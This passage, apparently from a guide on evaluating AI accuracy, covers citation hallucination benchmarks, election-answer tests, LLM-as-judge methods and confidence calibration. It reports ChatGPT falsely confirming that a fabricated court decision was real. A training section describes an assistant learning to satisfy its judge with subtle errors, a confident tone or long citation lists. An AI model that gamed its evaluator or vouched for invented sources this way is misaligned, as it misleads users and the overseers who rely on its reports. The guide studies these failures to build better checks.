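Searching a legal database is a more reliable way to check that a court decision exists than asking the model that cited it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that it was.

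Fan and colleagues measured both kinds of failure, sources that don't exist and sources that don't support the claim. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. A second model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation, and every prompt asked for citations. For every subject except coding, the researchers sampled five claims from each response, up to 1,500 for each model and subject. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed.

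| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |

Web search helped a lot in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases. Search was much better at preventing faulty references than unsupported content. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still had content that the source didn't support. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%.

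So a check that only looked for faulty references would have caught less than a quarter of the failures in the answers Opus wrote using search, and about an eighth of those in GPT-5.2's. One example in the paper is a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA is real, but its designers required questions whose answers do not change over time.

These rates are high partly because the test is hard. Half of the research questions came from papers with no more than 30 citations, and the models could not open PDF files that they found through search. A claim also failed whenever the evidence didn't support it, so some failed claims may be true. However, the researchers extracted only claims that came with a reference, so the rates leave out any false statements that a model made without one.

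Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response also reappeared later in the conversation, so it would make sense to check the assistant's first answer before the employee builds on it.

Judging whether sources support a claim takes the most time. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check a little over 120 claims from ten responses, or roughly five minutes a claim, because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. For the main test, the researchers used a language model with access to the full sources, and its verdicts matched the students' joint verdicts 87.9% of the time. The check therefore used external sources but still relied on a model to compare the claims with them.

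### When the record is incomplete, outdated or false

A document can seem to settle a question when an essential definition is in another document. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, studied this problem in South Korean fire-safety law. For example, whether a floor counts as "windowless" depends on its area, but the rule for measuring the area is in a separate decree. The researchers wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked documents. In one version of the test, they withheld the second document and added the option "cannot be determined", which was then the right answer.

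GPT-4o chose that option 72.1% of the time, and four open models chose it 43% to 54% of the time, though all five answered at least 79% of the questions correctly when they had both documents. All five models are old. More training on legal texts made two of them more accurate when they had everything they needed, but less likely to indicate that something was missing.

Missing documents are also common in practice. When Chae and colleagues searched the same body of law for documents relevant to real questions, even their best method placed only 55% of the relevant documents in the top ten results. Following citations from one document to the next helped. The policy assistant's checker should also follow references between policies if, for example, the parental leave policy refers to "eligible employees" and another policy defines who is eligible.

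The fire-safety study also shows that outdated rules can remain easy to find. South Korea replaced its fire code in 2022, but commercial search engines often ranked pages with the old rules highest because people had clicked on them so many times. An answer quoting one of those pages would pass a check that the source exists and supports the answer, but it would still be wrong because the rule is outdated.

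In other cases the source itself is false. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey results. By then, major poll aggregators had included its numbers, and *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the numbers had also reached AI platforms' answers about 15 election races. A checker could have confirmed that the polls existed and contained the figures, but the fraud was exposed only when an aggregator investigated the firm's raw data.

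### Questions about voting

Voting rules are a good subject for an accuracy test because election offices publish the answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms on common searches about 63 close races in the 2026 US midterms. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time.

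De la Fuente and colleagues obtained a similar figure in June with different questions. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were incomplete, for instance because they left out a deadline or a way to prove identity. The models therefore failed on about one answer in eight, or more than one in four if omissions count as failures. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

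Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher figure from a third test, in which Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The questions and the marking differed between tests, so the drop from 36% in May to 14% in October does not show that chatbots improved. De la Fuente and colleagues had also picked states with recent rule changes, where errors are more likely, and they reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have.

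In their study, the number and type of sources that a model cited had no clear connection with its accuracy, which is useful to know for anyone who judges an answer by its footnotes.

### Testing what a model knows

Factual benchmarks check a model's memory against stored answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

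The best models have since improved a lot. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon (54) first on a revised version of the test, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, which suggests they had not simply memorised the public set.

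The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. With its score of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no answer or a partial one to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 means that it got 22% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Leaving out partial answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered and Fable 5.1 about 76%.

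A company might prefer Carbon for questions that staff won't check, even though Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. But these scores measure recall from memory, and the policy assistant works from documents. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, is closer to the assistant's job. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

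### Choosing a check

The best starting point for choosing a check is the list of errors from the labelled sample. A check of totals is easy to run but would help the company little, because none of the 20 errors was arithmetic. The quotation search addresses more than half of the errors and is nearly as easy to run. In other fields, the choice depends on which rules and records exist.

| Field | Check to run first | What a person still has to judge |
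|---|---|---|
| Software | Tests that include unusual inputs | Whether the code is secure and easy to maintain |
| Mathematics | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the statement and axioms say what the author meant |
| Accounts | Totals, compared with the ledger | Whether the ledger entries are correct |
| Law | A search for each case, and for later decisions that overturn it | Whether the case supports the argument |
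| Medicine | The current guideline and the safe range of doses | Whether the guideline suits this patient |
| Elections | The state or county election office's website | Whether a new law or court ruling is about to change the rule |
| Agents that update records | The state of the database afterwards | Whether the agent should have made the change |

It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work, so that people read only the answers that pass it. But a check can also reject correct answers. A quotation search, for example, may reject one because of a changed comma, so somebody should look at a sample of the rejections to find out how often this happens.

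Some outputs, such as a market report's theory of why sales fell, have no rule or record to check them against, but they may still have consequences that someone can check. If a competitor's price cut caused the fall, sales should have dropped most in the towns where that competitor has shops. If they fell just as much elsewhere, the theory is probably wrong. Even if the drop was largest in those towns, several other explanations may fit equally well, and choosing among them takes judgement by an expert or another model.

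## Using a language model as a judge

The quotation search misses omitted exceptions and misread questions. Finding them requires reading the question, the answer and the policy together. A language model used as a judge can do this for all 10,000 answers, but it also makes mistakes, including some of the same ones as the assistant.

### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

A judge's prompt contains the question, the answer and instructions for marking it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options. The judge can mark one answer at a time, compare two or rank a longer list. It can do this with or without a reference answer, and it can also explain its decision.

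A verdict of "right" or "wrong" suits the policy assistant, because an employee gets a single answer and needs to know whether to rely on it. When comparing two answers, the judge picks the better one even if both are wrong, so comparisons are more useful for choosing between two versions of the assistant.

Scores give more detail but are harder to interpret. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash give marks out of 100 to 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models' marks clustered around 61. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models' marks typically differed by only about three. The models gave the weakest assignments nearly 12 points too many and first-class work about 12 too few. A company that accepted every answer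 above a fixed score would find many answers close to the threshold.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking. The company can turn its human markers' definition of a right answer into three criteria: the answer addresses the question, the current policy supports every claim, and nothing important is missing.

The judge should reject an answer that fails any of these criteria, naming the failed criterion and quoting the relevant policy so that a reviewer can check the rejection quickly.

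The rubric should also state that accurate extra detail is not an error. Chae and colleagues, in their study of fire-safety law, asked GPT-4o whether each answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official one. GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that were more specific than a short official answer. It rarely accepted wrong answers, but those it did accept included vague ones that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

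The evidence on rubrics is mixed. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that judges contradicted themselves about 16% less often when they wrote their own rubric for a question before comparing answers. But in the study of psychology assignments, giving the models a university's full marking criteria made none of them more accurate and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which models often applied a criterion in a different sense from the one defined in the prompt. The company should therefore try several prompts on labelled answers, including a very short one.

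### Questions that the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how a language model judges answers to questions it cannot answer correctly. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. One question is how a two-year telephone lease starting in April 2023 affects that year's accounts. The expense is $7,875, although the customer pays only $3,000 that year.

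Six models answered these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning. People marked each of the 1,200 answers three times, and five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers agreed with the human marks, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement).

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
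|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| One written by a person | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's verdicts were little better than chance on questions it couldn't answer. The other four judges also did worse on such questions. A correct reference answer largely solved the problem, and it could make the small model Qwen 2.5 7B a better judge than GPT-4o was without one. All these models are old. Newer ones can answer more questions, but they may still judge poorly on questions that are hard for them.

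Reference answers have to be correct, but the company could have a model draft them and a person check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. Their kappa was 0.46 without references and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. The check is needed because when Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test, they found that 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

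*RAVEL* (2026) supports the emphasis on references. It removed parts of a judge's prompt one at a time and found that removing the reference reduced the judge's agreement with human preferences the most.

For questions without a reference answer, the company can give the judge the policy. It should find the relevant sections with a search separate from the assistant's and supply them whole, because a judge given only the assistant's extracts can't detect that the assistant's search missed the right page. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assistant, which answers students' questions about postponing exams. The search returned no relevant passage for 4 of the 36 questions that the assistant's documents could answer, and the judge received the same search results as the assistant.

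### Testing the judge before use

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone setting up a judge. Several concern the test set, such as whether it includes hard cases and when the users stopped adjusting the judge. If the company keeps rewording the prompt until the judge gets every test answer right, the test score will overstate the judge's accuracy on new answers. The company should adjust the prompt on one batch of labelled answers and measure the error rates on another.

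The 200 labelled answers include only 20 wrong ones. If the judge rejects 12 of these, its true negative rate is 60%, with an interval from about 39% to 78%. The company needs more than 20 wrong answers, and should find them by labelling more random samples. It also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

A few artificial answers make a useful first test of a judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its judges three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A sound judge should give the reference solution a high mark and the other two low marks. The company could likewise give its judge a correct answer to the wrong question. If the judge accepts it, the judge will probably also accept answers based on a misreading of the question.

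### Order, length and familiar text

When a language model compares two answers, their order can decide which one it picks. Evaluators can test for this by running each comparison twice, swapping the answers, and counting how often the results conflict. Feng, Wang and colleagues found conflicts in 76% of pairs for Llama3-8B, a small older model, and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had conflicts in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers and their quality was similar. People did no better, with conflicts in about a third of pairs on complex tasks. Grading each answer in a separate prompt avoids the problem.

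Judges may also favour long answers. To test for this, the company can pad some labelled answers with sentences that repeat the question or the rule, and see whether the verdicts change. Corsi and colleagues compared marks with word count and 32 other features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Human marks correlated reliably with 5 of the 33 features, while the models' combined marks correlated with 20. A correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because good students may write in a more sophisticated way, but human markers read the same work and relied less on these features.

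Showing that a model favours its own text is harder, because that text may be better. In the test of the exam assistant, GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among those of seven models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, which had written none of the answers, also ranked GPT-5.4 first. GPT-5.4's lead was smaller than the random variation between runs, so Farinas and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out a bias.

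Human labels allow a more direct test of whether a judge favors its own answers, by comparing the share of its own wrong answers that it accepts with the share it accepts from other models. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers on average. The difference was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or had written it themselves. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that the preference depends on how familiar the text is to the judge, so a different model trained on similar text might show it too.

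The same labels show leniency, a tendency to accept wrong answers or mark them too generously. Three people gave the exam assistant an average of 1.24 out of 2 for correctness, while GPT-5.4, the judge, gave it 1.44. When a different way of running the same model raised the human average to 1.43, the judge's score rose much less. Anyone relying on the judge would therefore have underestimated how much the first, cheaper set-up reduced accuracy.

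### Errors shared with the producer

Suppose both the assistant and the judge misread "eligible employees" in the parental leave policy as all employees. The judge then accepts the assistant's wrong answer because it matches the judge's own. To estimate how often this happens, the company can have the judge answer the questions the assistant got wrong, without showing it the assistant's answers, and count how often it makes the same mistake.

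Adding a second judge helps less if the two judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose a company's model gives 1,000 wrong answers a month, each judge accepts 40% of them, and the company uses only answers that both accept. If the judges' errors were independent, 16% of the wrong answers would pass, or 160 a month. If the second judge accepted 80% of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, 320 would pass.

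Corsi and colleagues measured the overlap in marking errors among models from three companies. All three models marked too high or all three marked too low on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks was no more accurate than using the best single model. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they agreed least with the human markers.

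Asking the same judge again does not correct its errors either. When each model re-marked 165 assignments five times, it gave nearly the same marks and repeated the same errors.

### Agreement with human markers

Some recent judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges to score three aspects of models' work and compared the judges' scores with the combined labels of five experts. The kappas were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

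The exam assistant's judge did much worse. Its kappa for correctness was 0.14, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.60. The judge's kappa rose to 0.46 on the better answers from the second set-up. For the psychology assignments, both the scores and the best model varied by university. The best method scored 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A judge's good result in another organisation is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the company's policies.

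Some studies report correlation instead of kappa, which can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that gave every answer one point too few would have a perfect correlation with the human marks but would never agree with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found 36 judges with correlations of at least 0.80, but put only 27 in its top group after comparing their kappas with those of human markers.

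### What a judge adds to the policy assistant

Suppose the company's judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.6 when it checks the current assistant. When it checks a better assistant whose errors are harder to spot, its true negative rate falls to 0.3. The table shows the results for both assistants.

| | Current assistant | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before checking | 90% | 95% |
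| Right answers accepted | 8,100 | 8,550 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 400 | 350 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Right answers rejected | 900 | 950 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 600 | 150 |

With the current assistant, the judge raises accuracy from 90% to 8,100 ÷ 8,500 = 95.3%. With the better assistant, it raises accuracy only from 95% to 8,550 ÷ 8,900 = 96.1%. The better assistant makes half as many errors, but the number that reach staff falls only from 400 to 350.

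Rejected answers are also less likely to be wrong with the better assistant. Reviewers who spent five minutes on every rejected answer would find an error about every 12 minutes with the current assistant and every 37 minutes with the better one.

### Correcting the judge's estimate of accuracy

A company might also use the judge to track the assistant's accuracy each month. The share of answers that the judge accepts is a biased estimate, but the company can correct it if it knows the judge's error rates. Let p be the assistant's true accuracy and q the share that the judge accepts. Accepted answers are either right answers that the judge recognises or wrong answers that it misses:

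q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Collecting the terms in p gives

q = p × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR

and therefore

p = (q + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For the current assistant, the judge accepts 85% of answers, so p = (0.85 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 90%.

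Chae and colleagues published the figures needed to try the formula on real data. GPT-4o judged its own answers, using the official answer as a reference, and two people marked the same answers.

| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: right** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| **Judge: wrong** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge reported an accuracy of 62.1%, while people found 72.0%. Its true positive rate was 61.2 ÷ 72.0 = 0.850, and its true negative rate was 27.1 ÷ 28.0 = 0.968. The formula gives

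p = (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 ÷ 0.818 = 72.0%

This had to match the human figure, because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that people have not marked. For example, the judge accepted 44.0% of GPT-4o's answers when the model had to rely on documents from a search. If the judge's error rates were the same for these answers, the true accuracy was about 50%.

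The judge and the human markers agreed on 88.3% of answers, yet the judge's estimate of accuracy was nearly ten points too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) explain how this can happen in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If all the disagreements go the same way, the estimate is off by the full disagreement rate, which would be 11.7 points here. Nearly all the disagreements were over correct answers that the judge had rejected.

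### When the judge's error rates change

The formula still works when the assistant's accuracy changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. With the better assistant, the judge accepts 89% of answers. If the company corrects this figure using the old true negative rate of 0.6, it gets (0.89 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 98%, although the true accuracy is 95%. The company would conclude that the upgrade had removed four-fifths of the errors, when it had removed half.

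*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this mistake, which can distort any comparison of two models that uses one set of error rates for both. The size of the distortion depends on TPR + TNR − 1, the formula's denominator. When it is 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the share accepted changes the estimate by two points. When it is 0.2, as it is for the better assistant, the same error changes the estimate by five points. When it is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy.

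Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, corrects the judge's acceptance rate without estimating the two error rates. It takes the share of answers that the judge accepts in a large batch and adds the average difference between the human and judge marks in a labelled sample. For the current assistant, this gives 85% + (90% − 85%) = 90%. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the same month, the estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

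This method can give wrong estimates with old labels even when the judge hasn't changed. Suppose the assistant's accuracy drops to 80% while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge then accepts 80% of answers. Adding last month's difference of five points gives 85%, but the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct figure of 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason, and proposes a way to allocate the human labels that makes its estimate more precise. Old labels are unsafe for either method if the judge's error rates have also changed.

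Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the accuracy of the answers and both of the judge's error rates together. Their method finds the values that best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts, but allows only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. This restriction can introduce a small bias, but it makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce. Another version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. In their tests, this version's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative's. It helps when a judge is worse on some kinds of answer than on others, but it still needs human labels for a representative sample of the answers being measured.

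A judge also saves fewer human labels than one might expect. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the producer is right, then no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice their number. The policy judge falls under this limit, since it is correct on 87% of answers and the assistant on 90%. The exact limit is

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. Here r is 0.42, so the limit is 1.21. Two hundred human labels, combined with any number of the judge's verdicts, are worth at most about 243 human labels alone. This judge is much more useful for finding answers to review than for measuring accuracy.

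### Training the assistant to satisfy the judge

Developers also use a judge during training, rewarding a model for answers that the judge rates highly. This can improve the model, but it makes the judge's high ratings weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Suppose 60% of the assistant's answers to hard questions are right, 30% contain obvious errors and 10% contain subtle ones. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with subtle errors. The developers train the assistant to imitate the accepted answers, so its new answers have the same mix as the accepted ones. They then repeat the judging and training with the new answers.

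| | Right | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Judge accepts | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 66.0% | 70% |
| After one round | 81.8% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 30% |
| After two rounds | 85.3% | 0.5% | 14.2% | 89.6% | 13% |

The training works at first because it removes most of the obvious errors. But accuracy can never rise above 86%, because the judge accepts right answers and subtle errors equally often, so training doesn't favor the right answers over the subtle errors. The judge hasn't changed, but its true negative rate has fallen from 70% to 13% because nearly all the remaining errors are subtle ones, which it usually misses. If the company corrected the final acceptance rate using the judge's original error rates, it would estimate an accuracy of 99%.

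Real training can make this worse by teaching the model new ways to satisfy the judge, such as a confident tone or a long list of citations. In training, the judge must also often choose between similar answers from a single model, and Feng, Wang and colleagues found that judges are least consistent on this kind of comparison.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when developers reword the assistant's prompt until the judge's scores improve, or generate ten answers and keep the one with the highest score. Using another company's model to judge the result avoids some of the problem, but that model may miss the same subtle errors. The developers therefore need a fresh random sample of the new assistant's answers, with human labels they have not used for training or choosing a prompt.

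## Comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy

The policy assistant could save its reviewers time by stating its confidence in each answer. If it gave 99% to answers that were nearly always right and lower figures to doubtful ones, reviewers would know which to check. But the confidence comes from the same model as the answer, so it may be wrong too. The company can find out how far to trust the confidence figures by comparing them with the labels people have already given to 200 answers.

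### Ways to obtain a confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.9, and "Darwin" has a probability of 0.99 after "Charles", then "Charles Darwin" has a probability of about 0.89.

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low probabilities even when they are right. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a product of only 0.36. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the fiftieth root of the product for a fifty-token answer, giving 0.98 again. The correction doesn't help when a right answer has several wordings. For example, "£40" and "up to £40" split the probability between them, so each may look doubtful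 even though the model nearly always gives the right limit.

Reasoning can also make token probabilities a poor measure of confidence. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they compared token probabilities with accuracy in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Many commercial developers also withhold the probabilities or release only a few of them.

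Asking the model for a percentage is simpler. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer a multiple-choice question and add a whole number from 0 to 100. They explained in the prompt that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. This method works with any model, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer. Models tend to favour round numbers, as people do. When Michael and colleagues asked for predictions of people's lifespans, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models. For the three models that also supplied token probabilities, the stated percentages were usually slightly closer to the models' accuracy than the token probabilities were.

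Kadavath and colleagues tried two other methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early and much-cited study of whether models can assess their own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes both. For P(True), researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values as it processes questions, each labeled by whether the model answered correctly.

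A probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Once it is trained, running it takes less compute than generating one token, according to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

The policy assistant runs on a commercial model, so suppose the company asks it for a percentage.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

The assistant uses only three percentages for the 200 labelled answers.

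| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120 | 114 | 95% | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| 90% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 70% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **200** | **180** | **90%** | | **0.044** |

A reliability diagram plots these groups with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. Here the assistant is overconfident at 99% and 90%, where the points lie below the diagonal, and underconfident at 70%, where the point lies above it.

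The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means the sum over the groups. For the assistant, the sum is 0.024 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so evaluators often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The assistant's average confidence is 93.4%, so it is overconfident by 3.4 percentage points.

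Most models use more than three percentages, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90%. The choice of bins can change the result. If the company put the 90% and 70% answers into one bin, overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel, and the calibration error would fall from 0.044 to 0.034.

Chance also inflates the average calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant that used these three percentages would have an error of about 0.02 on samples of this size, because the number of right answers in each group varies. Only the 99% group gives clear evidence of overconfidence. If the true accuracy there were 99%, the company would expect about one wrong answer in 120, and would see six or more in only about one of every 700 samples of that size. The 70% group has 20 answers, too few to show that the assistant is underconfident there.

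### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a different measure in 1950, in a paper on checking weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

For answer i, p_i is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 99% confidence adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.99² = 0.9801.

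| Stated confidence | From right answers | From wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 114 × 0.0001 = 0.01 | 6 × 0.9801 = 5.88 |
| 90% | 51 × 0.01 = 0.51 | 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 |
| 70% | 15 × 0.09 = 1.35 | 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 |

The sum is 17.49, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.087. The six wrong answers at 99% confidence account for a third of the score, although they are only 3% of the answers.

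Squaring the differences removes any reward for exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one, so any other stated probability makes the expected score worse. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

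The remaining term, q(1 − q), depends on the answer's chance of being right, and stating a different percentage can't reduce it. A model can therefore get a low Brier score just by answering easy questions, so comparing models' Brier scores is fair only when they answer the same questions.

### The area under the ROC curve

Reviewers who can check only some of the answers need a confidence that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The area under the ROC curve measures this kind of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

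area = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones form 3,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,851 pairs, the two tie in 1,218, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 531. Counting each tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is (1,851 + 609) ÷ 3,600 = 0.68. Perfect separation would give 1, and random percentages would give 0.5 on average.

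The name comes from a graph that plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls. The area under that curve equals the result of the pair count.

### A model that always says 90%

Suppose another assistant gives the same 200 answers but states 90% for all of them.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under the curve |
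|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with three percentages | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.68 |
| Assistant that always says 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |

The second assistant is perfectly calibrated on this sample, because exactly 90% of its answers are right. But its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check, so a company that compared only calibration errors would pick the wrong assistant.

The area under the curve can mislead in the opposite way because it depends only on the order of the percentages. If the first assistant halved every percentage, it would state 49.5% for answers that are right 95% of the time, and the area would still be 0.68. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but here the two assistants' scores differ by only 0.003. Reporting all three measures with the reliability diagram makes sense.

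### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues wrote a set of questions called LifeEval to test how confidence changes with difficulty. In one question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the task is to guess the age at which he will die and estimate how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers did not need to follow real people. They made the question harder or easier by changing the margin to 1, 10 or 20 years, leaving the rest almost unchanged.

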